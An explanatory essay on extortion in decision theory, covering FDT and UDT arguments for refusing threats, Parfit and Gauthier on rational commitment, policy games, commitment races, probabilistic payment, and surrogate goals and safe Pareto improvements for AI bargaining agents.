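FDT's hypotheticals can be logically impossible. Logic determines what a function returns for a given input, so if the victim's procedure returns "refuse", it could not have returned "pay". Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. CDT also involves impossible cases,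 because its hypothetical for refusing the letter contains a perfect predictor who has made a mistake.

Subjunctive dependence also matters to UDT, because choosing a policy is not always enough. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that chose between policies would refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pay in Retro Blackmail, where its choice has no causal effect on the copy. To refuse there, the agent must treat its own choice and the copy's as a single output. Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, and describe it as the second half of UDT.

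### Making the threat inconsistent

Refusal still looks paradoxical when the extortioner predicts perfectly. If he writes only to people who will pay, a victim who receives his letter and refuses has done something impossible. An anonymous correspondent raised a similar worry about XOR Blackmail with Soares, and suspected that problems with perfect predictors are often self-contradictory. Soares's replies appear in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group behind FDT.

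Soares agrees that the victim can induce a contradiction, but thinks every decision works this way. A deterministic program that lists its options, models the outcome of each and outputs the best can only output that one option. Outputting any other would contradict how the program works, although it had to consider the others to reject them. People write such programs so that a bad output would be a contradiction.

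He works this out for XOR Blackmail, which has four conceivable outcomes: termites with or without the letter, and no termites with or without the letter. Because the predictor is accurate, only two of these are possible for any given homeowner. If she would refuse, the letter comes exactly when the house has termites, and if she would pay, it comes exactly when the house has none. Her choice determines which two outcomes are possible, but termites are equally likely either way. Paying therefore costs her $1,000 whenever the house has no termites, and gains her nothing except that the letter comes when the house is sound.

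Mechanical Blackmail also has four combinations, depending on whether the letter comes and whether the victim would pay. Because the extortioner predicts her accurately, only two are possible. Either the letter comes and she pays, or no letter comes and she would have refused. Her choice here determines more than the timing of bad news, because the program runs only if she would pay.

Before making his prediction, the extortioner doesn't know which of these combinations is consistent, so he has to work out what the victim would do if she received the letter. If she would refuse, he doesn't send it, and the situation he imagined never happens. Soares's summary is that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." Ben Levinstein, his co-author on a related paper, compares this to backward induction, which also involves working out what a player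 would do at a point in the game that rational players never reach.

This removes the paradox when the extortioner predicts perfectly. But if the extortioner can make mistakes, a victim who would refuse may still receive the letter. Refusing then involves no contradiction, and it costs her $1,000,000.

### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Philosophers argued about victims in this position well before anyone proposed UDT or FDT. Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that it could be rational to make oneself irrational to escape a threat. Parfit (1984) then asked in *Reasons and Persons* whether this also makes the later refusal rational.

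He imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide his dispositions from the other. One has made himself a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him, and he uses a bomb to make the other his slave. The slave can escape only by becoming a threat-ignorer. He does so, partly by making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, and is freed. Then the threat-fulfiller has a lapse of memory and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the other has just picked. The threat-ignorer knows that the threat is serious and refuses anyway.

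Parfit grants that it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition and the belief that went with it, but denies that this makes the belief true. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, returned to the case to test David Gauthier's views. It would be best, he says, to appear to be a threat-ignorer while remaining prudent. If other people can see through the pretence, it may be better to actually have the disposition, but that does not show that acting on it is rational. Parfit accepts that the policy is useful but rejects step 4 of the argument for refusing.

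Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends something close to that step, although his main example is a promise. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he will gain nothing by returning his neighbor's help. He is a poor liar, and the neighbor is a good judge of sincerity. If the farmer chooses each act by its consequences from that moment on, he knows he won't return the help and can't sincerely say he will. The neighbor therefore doesn't help him, and each harvests alone.

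Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons and should compare whole courses of action. The best one open to him is to give a sincere assurance and then keep it. He would gain more by giving a sincere assurance and breaking it, but nobody can choose that combination, since being sincere means intending to keep one's word. Gauthier denies that the farmer has done as well as a rational person can, because being rational does not limit what a person is able to do, as a lack of some talent might. The farmer is able to return the help. If his reasons are supposed to come from his aim of having a good life, it is troubling that acting on them leaves him with a worse one.

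Soares and Fallenstein name Gauthier as a forerunner of policy selection, but his version has a condition that theirs lacks. MacIntosh (2022) reads Gauthier's article as claiming, among other things, that a rational person never carries out an intention when he expects to end up worse off than he would have been without it. The farmer meets this condition, because harvesting together and returning the help is still better for him than harvesting alone. Bob apparently does not meet it once the timer is running. Without his intention to refuse, he would have paid Alice $1,000, and if he acts on it he loses $10,000. Gauthier's principle thus supports keeping a promise one would gain by breaking more clearly than it supports refusing an extortioner who has threatened anyway.

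Yudkowsky and Soares do not accept this limit, and they defend step 4 in three ways. One of their arguments starts from the fact that, under both CDT and EDT, the victim should buy a binding commitment to refuse in advance. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Doing so also spares the victim from paying for the commitment and from needing the foresight to arrange it.

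Another argument for refusing is that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. A victim who would pay after reading an extortioner's letter can be better off if the extortioner knows that no letter can reach her, while a victim who would refuse has no reason to make herself unreachable.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up with more of what they want. Schwarz rejects this way of judging decisions because a situation can reward people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is unfair if it punishes people for the theory they follow, but not if it punishes them for predictions about their actions. By that standard Mechanical Blackmail is fair, because the extortioner responds only to what his victim would do, and any theory could have recommended refusing.

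None of this would persuade someone fully committed to CDT. In the exchange MIRI published, Soares concedes that CDT is internally consistent and that no argument could make a true CDT agent want to use another theory for problems that began in its past. He is addressing people who are still undecided and may find it absurd that an agent would pass up a chance to protect itself against Retro Blackmail. He also believes that people can follow his advice without a ritual of commitment, much as they keep a promise after the reason for making it has passed.

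## The extortioner who threatens no matter what

The case for refusing assumes that the extortioner's choice depends on the victim's policy. But Alice can adopt a policy too, of threatening Bob whatever he is going to do. Refusing would then cost him $10,000 without preventing the threat, and if he knows her policy, he will be tempted to pay. She seems to have the same kind of reason to ignore his refusals as he has to ignore her threats.

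In the LessWrong discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter recommended ignoring extortion except from an adversary who attempts it regardless of his chance of success. Another reader answered that an extortioner's best strategy is therefore to threaten regardless, and that many real extortioners probably do, because someone who spreads ransomware can't find out in advance who will pay. The reply was that threatening everybody is the best strategy only if enough people pay, and that an unconditional extortioner, one who threatens whether or not he expects payment, would start a war among people who refuse and lose it. The response was agreement, with the added point that an unconditional refuser would fare no better among unconditional extortioners.

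Alice's figures support both of the later comments. If only one person in five pays, she loses an average of $200 per threat. A refuser facing extortioners who threaten regardless loses $10,000 each time, when he could have lost only $1,000 by paying.

The ransomware example conflates two kinds of extortioner. A gang that can't predict whether a particular victim will pay may still give up if too few victims do, so victims may deter it collectively even though no single victim can. An unconditional extortioner would keep making threats even at a loss.

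### The game between policies

Suppose Bob chooses a policy of either paying or refusing. Alice chooses between never threatening, threatening only people she expects to pay, and always threatening. She predicts Bob accurately, and her timer carries out every threat he refuses.

| Alice's policy | Bob's policy is to pay | Bob's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Never threaten | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |
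| Threaten only expected payers | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |
| Always threaten | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching while the other's policy stays the same. Three of the six pairs qualify. If Bob refuses and Alice never threatens, she would lose $500 by switching to always threatening, and he would gain nothing by switching to paying. If he refuses and she threatens only expected payers, switching to paying would lose him $1,000. If he pays and she always threatens, he would lose another $9,000 by switching to refusing, and she already gets the most she can.

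The remaining pairs are unstable. If Alice never threatens and Bob would pay, she passes up $1,000. If Alice is a selective extortioner and Bob pays, he could stop her by refusing. If she always threatens and he always refuses, each of them would rather give way.

Refusal and payment are thus both equilibria, since each is stable once the players expect it, but a stricter criterion seems to favour refusal. Against a payer, Alice gets $1,000 whether she threatens everyone or only expected payers, and against a refuser she saves $500 by being selective. The selective policy therefore weakly dominates the unconditional one, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. If Bob is sure that Alice won't choose a weakly dominated policy, he can safely refuse.

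This only works if Alice can find out for free what Bob would do. If finding out costs her $10, she makes $990 from a payer by checking first and $1,000 by threatening without checking, so neither policy dominates. Only two pairs of policies are then stable: Bob refuses and Alice never threatens, or Bob pays and Alice always threatens.

Weak dominance also takes Bob's policy as given, but the purpose of being unconditional is to change it. Whoever settles on a policy first gets the outcome they prefer. If Bob learns Alice's policy before he settles on his own, he will refuse a selective extortioner and pay an unconditional one, so she gains $1,000 by being unconditional. If she learns his policy before settling on hers, he loses nothing if his policy is to refuse and $1,000 if it is to pay.

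### When both sides follow the same theory

Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares have asked whether a victim who follows their theory would refuse an extortioner who follows it too. One of them posed the question with a cookie, worth 1 to whoever has it. The victim owns the cookie, and the extortioner has drafted a letter threatening to destroy the universe, himself included, unless he gets it. If he sends the letter and the victim hands over the cookie, the extortioner gets 1 and the victim gets 0. If he sends it and the victim keeps the cookie, both get minus infinity.

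A victim who resolves to keep the cookie is in effect threatening that if the extortioner sends his letter, they will both be destroyed. The payoffs are the same if the two swap places. The reader argued that a theory that recommended standing firm to the victim would therefore also recommend it to the extortioner, and the universe would end. Handing over a cookie is better than that, so the theory can't recommend refusing every threat.

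Another reader objected that the argument needs the two positions to be exactly alike. In FDT, Bob's choice determines Alice's only if both are outputs of the same function, and a small difference between their situations may mean that they aren't. Alice risks $500 and Bob $10,000, so the same procedure could lead her to stand firm and him to give in.

The objector also tried fixing one agent's procedure and working out how the other should respond. The answer depends on which agent's procedure is fixed first, as it does for Alice and Bob. Mechanical Blackmail doesn't resolve this, because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the extortioner runs his program only if he predicts payment. They leave open what he would do if he chose his own policy by FDT.

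### Extortion in a population

Competition may settle which policy wins if theory doesn't. *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, a short story inspired by a 2019 email from Jessica Taylor, describes one such competition. Agents meet in random pairs, and each names a number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each agent receives the number she named. Otherwise both get nothing. Agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants.

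The original inhabitants follow CDT and name 5 when they meet. Then 9-bots arrive, which always name 9. A CDT agent who meets one takes the 9 as fixed and names 1, because naming more would get it nothing. If CDT agents make up a share p of the population, they average 5p + (1 − p), while the 9-bots average 9p, because two 9-bots get nothing from each other. These averages are equal when p is one fifth, so the 9-bots spread until they outnumber the CDT agents four to one. Everyone then averages 1.8, down from the 5 that the original inhabitants used to get.

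A CDT agent named Funk-tunul realises that her relatives will give in to anyone who names 9. She starts announcing 9 to them but still names 1 to the 9-bots. She averages 9 × 1/5 + 1 × 4/5 = 2.6 and leaves nearly one and a half times as many descendants as the average agent. If she had also defied the 9-bots, she would have averaged 1.8 like everyone else.

Funk-tunul's descendants name 5 to one another, and as their numbers grow they reconsider giving way to the 9-bots. Suppose that CDT agents, descendants and 9-bots each make up a third of the population. If the descendants give way, they average 5 and the 9-bots average 6. If they defy the 9-bots, they average about 4.7 and the 9-bots average 3. Defiance lowers the descendants' average slightly but halves that of the 9-bots, so the descendants now multiply faster than the 9-bots.

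The story's author admits in a note that its assumptions don't quite produce the ending, because defiance always lowers the descendants' own payoff. One commenter worked out that defiance makes sense if the descendants care about their share of later generations, but CDT agents with the same aim would apparently behave the same way. Another commenter observed that a population that named 5 to everyone would leave the 9-bots with nothing. Strictly speaking, the 9-bots are hard bargainers and not extortioners, since refusing one leaves an agent no worse off than never meeting it. The story is therefore weak evidence that one decision theory resists extortion better than another. Its arithmetic does support the comments under Soares's essay, because Funk-tunul would have lost by defying the 9-bots alone, and her descendants can drive the 9-bots out only once there are enough descendants.

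### Racing to commit

Alice and Bob meet only once, so no later generations can select between their policies. The outcome depends on who commits to a policy first, and *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this can push both sides into committing too soon. Kokotajlo is concerned with agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's malice produced their options. He calls such agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. In Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, each would want to be the first to throw out the steering wheel.

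Kokotajlo explains that whether an agent commits first depends on what it has learned about the other's commitments by then, not on clock time. Thinking is therefore risky, because if Bob works out by reasoning alone that Alice will threaten him regardless, he is in the same position as if she had told him. An agent who fears this has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other side, but it may then overlook something important.

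If Alice and Bob each commit without knowing what the other will do, both can lose. Suppose that Alice can't read Bob and thinks there is an even chance that he pays. She expects to gain $250 by threatening him, so she sets the timer. Bob thinks it 95 percent likely that she can read him and would leave a refuser alone. He estimates that refusing would cost him $500 on average and paying would cost $1,000, so he commits to refusing. Alice loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000, although each chose the better policy by their own estimates.

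Well-meaning agents can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into a war.

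Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are rare in human society. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves to a course of action, while a program can do so by altering its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't make herself do it. Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is serious.

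DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that being updateless removes only careless commitments, such as those of an agent who never considered a fair compromise. An updateless agent needn't rush to commit, because it can later do whatever it would have wanted to commit to. But if two updateless agents both avoid letting their policies depend on each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken in which neither sees the other's move. Each has reason to stand firm to the extent that it expects the other to swerve, and nothing guarantees that their expectations will match.

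*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, proposes that an agent protect itself by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and claimed only that, if the two sides' commitments overlap only slightly, the proposal might keep the overlap from escalating into disaster. Another idea is to delay when commitments take effect, so that each side can see the other's and withdraw its own. That might prevent some crashes, but it would create new races over how to use the delay.

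### Binding oneself by promising a reward

An extortioner can win such a race only if the victim can verify that he has bound himself. The timer and the virus bind him by making the harm automatic. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the extortioner doesn't attack the victim himself. He demands a fee and commits that, if the victim declines, he will reward a third person for doing something that hurts the victim.

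Suppose Bob and Carol run rival shops. Carol makes $5,000 a month at her current prices and would make $4,000 if she cut them, but a price cut would cost Bob $3,000 a month. Alice tells Bob that unless he pays her, she will give Carol $1,100 to cut her prices for a month. If he refuses, Carol gains $100 by accepting, so Bob does better to pay any fee below $3,000. Once he has refused, Alice would rather keep the $1,100, so the scheme works only if she can't back out.

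Ramírez and colleagues suggest that smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically, could make such promises credible. Their conditions for success include that the original game and the game after a refusal each have a single stable outcome, so that everyone knows what the reward will change. In their model, the extortioner also commits first, and the victim can then only accept or decline. The model therefore explains how an extortioner can exploit a victim who responds to a commitment, but it doesn't cover a victim who has already visibly bound himself to decline.

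### Boulders and agents that resemble them

Defenders of refusal respond by asking why the extortioner threatens unconditionally. If Alice decided to do so because she expected people to give in, then her threat does depend on how victims respond, through that earlier decision. Victims who pay make the decision profitable. On this view, Bob should refuse her just as he would refuse an extortioner who had studied him personally.

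An extortioner who threatens no matter what is usually compared to a falling boulder. It makes sense for a driver to swerve to avoid a boulder, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to fall. But if someone makes herself as unstoppable as a boulder because drivers swerve, then swerving gives her a reason to do so, and a driver whose policy is to swerve will meet more people like her. The same is true if she sends a machine in her place, or an employee with no authority to negotiate, because the person who chose to send them still stands to gain when the driver swerves.

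The reply relies on the history of the threat, much as Elhauge's baseline does. Kokotajlo's consequentialists ignore that history, which makes them easy to exploit.

Bob may not know why an extortioner threatens no matter what. Some extortioners would go on threatening people even if nobody had ever paid. Refusing one of them costs Bob $10,000 and deters nobody, so he should pay. Others have committed themselves to threatening no matter what because they expect to profit from it, and they will try to look exactly like the first kind. If Bob refuses both kinds, he loses $10,000 whenever he meets the first. If he pays both, he loses only $1,000 each time, but he encourages imitators. Which policy is cheaper depends on how common the first kind is and how many imitators payment attracts.

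Defenders of refusal answer that a victim can weigh this uncertainty like any other. That seems right, but it means Bob can't simply resolve to refuse every threat. He has to estimate where the threat came from, and the extortioner has a reason to mislead him. Refusal can fail even when Bob's estimate is correct. If Alice committed to threatening no matter what because she mistakenly believed that people like Bob would pay, then on this view he should still refuse, and he loses everything.

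### Are the two sides' problems symmetric?

Alice can apply the boulder argument to Bob. He adopted his policy of refusing in order to influence her, so by the same reasoning she should ignore it and threaten him anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, regards this symmetry as the central difficulty. DiGiovanni raises it against people who think an agent can settle a dispute by committing to a fair policy. They assume that the other side will see the commitment and make its best response. But they don't intend to respond that way to the other side's commitments, because that would leave them open to exploitation, and the other side may reason the same way.

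FDT's case for refusal depends on the extortioner predicting the victim's response before he decides whether to threaten her. If he chooses not to predict it, her policy can't influence his decision.

Alice's choice might still be linked to Bob's if they reasoned in the same way. DiGiovanni doubts that such a link is common. Two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation, which evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, with one doing well by holding firm and the other by compromising. Without a strong link, Bob can infer little about Alice's choice from his own decision to refuse.

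Something outside the argument might still break the symmetry. Potential victims share an interest in being left alone and might cooperate against an extortioner. DiGiovanni adds that a wider range of agents accept fair demands than aggressive ones, which makes aggression riskier. He expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but objects to treating this as guaranteed. Other asymmetries help the extortioner. Alice loses $500 in a crash, while Bob loses $9,000 more than he would by paying, so holding out is worthwhile for her at a much higher risk of a crash. An agent that barely minds conflict and is confident the other will back down has even less reason to be selective.

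An audience can help either the extortioner or the victim. Suppose Alice has twenty possible victims who are watching one another. If one refuses, she may want to carry out her threat to show the other nineteen that she is serious. Doing so costs her $500 and each payment brings in $1,000, so it is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of payers among the nineteen by more than one half. Her threat is then credible without a timer or a special decision theory, because an ordinary causal reasoner would punish the refuser for the sake of the later income.

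When one victim faces many possible extortioners, the advantage shifts to the victim, because each extortioner has no other victims with whom to build a reputation. A government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists is in this position.

Audiences also treat extortion differently from brinkmanship, in which someone threatens to wreck a deal that would benefit both sides unless he gets better terms. A reputation for carrying out threats helps an extortioner because his victims can't avoid him, but people who have seen a trader wreck one deal will offer him fewer and worse ones.

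The one-shot case excludes all of these effects. With many extortioners and many victims, each side wants to make an example of the other, and an extortioner may attack or hold back for reasons unrelated to the person he is threatening.

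## Paying with a probability too low to reward the threat

A victim who never pays loses $10,000 whenever an extortioner threatens him anyway, either because she has misread him or because she has committed herself to threatening everyone. Some defenders of refusal therefore think that never paying goes further than deterrence requires. Alice breaks even on a threat if Bob pays with probability one third. If the probability is lower, she expects to lose money by threatening him, so Bob can sometimes pay and still deter her.

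### Unfair offers and reckless drivers

The idea comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the split, neither player gets anything. A responder who thinks an even split is fair could reject every offer below $5. That gives the proposer no reason to make a low offer, but the responder gets nothing if the proposer makes one anyway.

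Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts a low offer just rarely enough that the proposer would have done better to offer a fair split. A proposer who offers $4 of $10 keeps $6 if the responder accepts. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5. The responder expects about $3.33, compared with nothing from refusing outright. In general, the responder accepts an offer of x dollars, where x is below 5, with a probability just under 5 / (10 − x), which is just under 5/9 for an offer of $1.

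A simpler rule is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered. An even split is still the proposer's best offer, but the responder accepts $4 only 40 percent of the time and rejects half of the fair offers. Yudkowsky's rule has him accept as often as he can without making low offers more profitable than fair ones. It also lets people with different ideas of fairness reach a deal most of the time, since a proposer who sincerely believes he deserves $6 gets it in about five cases out of six. Even an offer of $1 succeeds more than half the time. In more complicated dealings, ideas of fairness may differ so much that deals fail far more often. A responder who changes his own idea of fairness to prevent this may give others a reason to insist on more.

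The same calculation works for Chicken. Suppose that a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, and a crash costs each of them 100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2, which we can take as the fair outcome. If the other driver has committed herself to going straight, you swerve with a probability p such that

5p − 100(1 − p) < 2,

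which means that p must be below 102/105, or about 97.1 percent. At 97 percent she expects 1.85, so she would have done better to agree to the coin toss. You expect to lose about 4, compared with 100 if you never swerve.

### From unfair offers to extortion

An extortioner compares threatening with leaving the victim alone, which gives her zero. The victim should therefore pay with a probability p just below her break-even, (C + K) / (C + D). If she threatens him anyway, his expected loss is

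pD + (1 − p)H = H − p(H − D).

Bob's probability of paying, p, must be under one third to make the threat unprofitable for Alice. At 0.33, she gains $330 on average from payments and loses $335 on average from pressing the button. K is zero throughout the table.

| Case | Break-even | p | Extortioner expects | Victim expects to lose if threatened | Loss if he never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
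| Alice and Bob | 1/3 | 0.33 | −$5 | $7,030 | $10,000 |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | 3/5 | 0.59 | −$2.5 million | $120.5 million | $150 million |
| Mechanical Blackmail | about 0.999001 | 0.999 | −$1 | $1,999 | $1,000,000 |

Paying with some probability, rather than always refusing, reduces the victim's expected loss by the largest proportion in Mechanical Blackmail, where publishing the secret would ruin the extortioner too. She can pay 999 times in 1,000 and he will still be worse off on average than if he had never threatened her.

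When punishing Bob costs Alice little, the saving almost disappears. If her button cost only $10, Bob would have to keep p below 10/1,010, or about 1 percent, and paying that often would save him only about $90 of his $10,000. As C and K approach zero, the break-even probability does too. If both are zero, any chance of payment makes the threat profitable, so Bob again has to refuse every time.

If Bob pays with probability p, he has less need to know why an extortioner is threatening him. She loses money on average, and he loses less than if he always refused, whether she would have threatened him anyway or is only imitating someone who would. This doesn't remove the symmetry objection, because Alice could still commit to threatening him in the hope that he will abandon his rule and always pay.

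### What each side has to know

If Alice knows Bob's policy and cares only about money, Bob does equally well whether p is 0 or 0.33, because she leaves him alone in both cases. The higher probability helps only if she threatens him anyway, and it leaves less room for error. Alice expects to lose $500 by threatening someone who never pays, but only $5 by threatening Bob when p is 0.33. If she overestimates p as 0.4, she expects to gain $100 and sets the timer. In the one-shot case she has no record of his past payments to estimate p from, and she may find it easier to recognise someone who never pays than to tell 33 percent from 40 percent.

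The extortioner must also be unable to predict the victim's die roll, or the figures in the table don't apply. If she could predict it, she would threaten him only when he was going to pay. In Mechanical Blackmail, the extortioner predicts the victim perfectly. If that includes random choices, a victim who pays 999 times in 1,000 loses $999 on average, whereas one who never pays loses nothing.

Bob has to know C. Suppose he thinks pressing the button costs Alice $500, but it really costs her $100. She then breaks even if he pays one time in eleven, so by paying 33 percent of the time he gives her an average profit of $263. An extortioner therefore has a reason to exaggerate what punishing Bob would cost her. The rule comes with the advice to pay nothing if you know nothing about the extortioner's payoffs, and otherwise to keep p low enough that you are sure the threat is unprofitable. Uncertainty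 about C thus moves Bob closer to always refusing. If all he knows is that C is at least $100, he has to keep p below about 9 percent.

Alice might also find a cheaper way to punish. If pressing a new button costs her $400, her break-even probability falls to two sevenths, and she makes an average profit of $62 per threat against a victim who still pays 33 percent of the time. Bob can prevent this by committing to the formula instead of a fixed number, so that a cheaper button lowers p. Alice then gains nothing from the cheaper button, but Bob loses more if she threatens him anyway.

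Carrying out a threat can also bring rewards, which reduce C. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions members of the mafia who gain authority by doing so and school bullies who gain status. The one-shot case has no audience to impress, but an extortioner who enjoys revenge also has a lower C. If she enjoys it so much that C + K is below zero, she profits by threatening even someone who never pays.

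### Surrogate goals

Under this rule, Bob still loses everything about two times in three when Alice threatens him anyway. Another approach is to make threats less harmful when they are carried out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that a potential victim adopt an additional, otherwise meaningless goal for extortioners to threaten instead of what she really values. In his example, a woman who wants money but cares more about staying alive acquires an intense aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. An extortioner can now threaten to make such a sphere unless she pays. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

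Few people could change their goals like this, and Baumann mainly has artificial agents in mind. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a man's business unless he leaves the local market. If an AI agent makes such decisions for the man, he can instruct it to treat the rival burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the threat fails and the rival carries it out, the rival loses $100 and the man loses nothing.

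Bob could use an agent that treats Alice burning $500 of her own money as at least as bad as Bob losing $10,000. Suppose the agent pays half the time. Alice expects to gain $250 from either threat, but Bob expects to lose $500 if she threatens to burn her money and $5,500 if she threatens to press the button. Baumann says surrogate goals can be combined with other defences, and paying with a low probability is one such defence. If the agent pays 33 percent of the time, Alice expects to lose $5 by making a threat, and Bob expects to lose $330 if she threatens to burn her money anyway.

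This works only if the extortioner believes that the victim has really adopted the new goal. If he thinks it is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before. Once she has the goal, she has a reason to hide it, so Baumann thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. She might even want to protect her new aversion with another surrogate goal, and would have to commit not to. An updateless agent could avoid this problem by keeping its goals and adopting a policy of responding to threats about spheres as it would to threats against its life.

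The surrogate goal also shouldn't interfere with the rest of her life, which is why Baumann chose something that almost never occurs naturally. It should also leave extortion exactly as attractive as before, because she will face more threats if extortion becomes more profitable. If it becomes less profitable, extortioners may punish people for adopting such goals by targeting what those people originally cared about. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before any defence that hurts extortioners, so that they retaliate against the surrogate goal instead of what she originally cared about.

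Keeping the two threats equally attractive is hard because the price of platinum may change, and one extortioner may find spheres easier to make than another. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information of this kind as a main obstacle. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) mathematically models a case in which only the extortioner knows what he would lose by carrying out each threat, including through damage to his reputation and other people's reactions. Not knowing these losses also makes it hard for Bob to choose p.

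Even if the costs match, an extortioner has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if the agent minds both equally. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent's owner could make it slightly less willing to pay when a threat targets him directly. But if an extortioner overlooks the surrogate goal and threatens the owner anyway, the agent would be less willing to pay to protect him.

They tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired responses, worked much better. So did a three-step method in which the model identified a threat to burn money, translated it into the corresponding ordinary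 threat, and responded to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Some of them at first seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, so the researchers adjusted the instructions to get more varied behavior. The experiment shows that a model can be made to respond to both threats in nearly the same way. It did not test whether extortioners would switch to the harmless threat.

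### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a representative, who either sends an army to demand the desert or lets the other country have it. If both representatives send armies, the countries go to war.

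The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, make any demands in words, and treat two conflicting demands as if they were as bad as a war. The table lists the first country's payoff first.

| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs they are told to assume without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
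| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Where those choices would have led to war, they now lead only to conflicting demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In one equilibrium of the original game, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and avoiding it raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

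Neither country has to predict what its representative will do or agree with the other on a fair division. But Oesterheld and Conitzer have to assume that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way and never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other gives matching ones, since otherwise one could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

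DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies. If the result would be wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original strategies. For example, two people who insist on different times for a meeting might both accept a third time that is neither's first choice but is better than not meeting.

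DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee himself the lowest payoff he gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. With this guarantee, the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, nobody ends up worse off than if he had given in completely. If the result applied to Bob's case, he would lose at most $1,000 even if both sides stood firm. One assumption is that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

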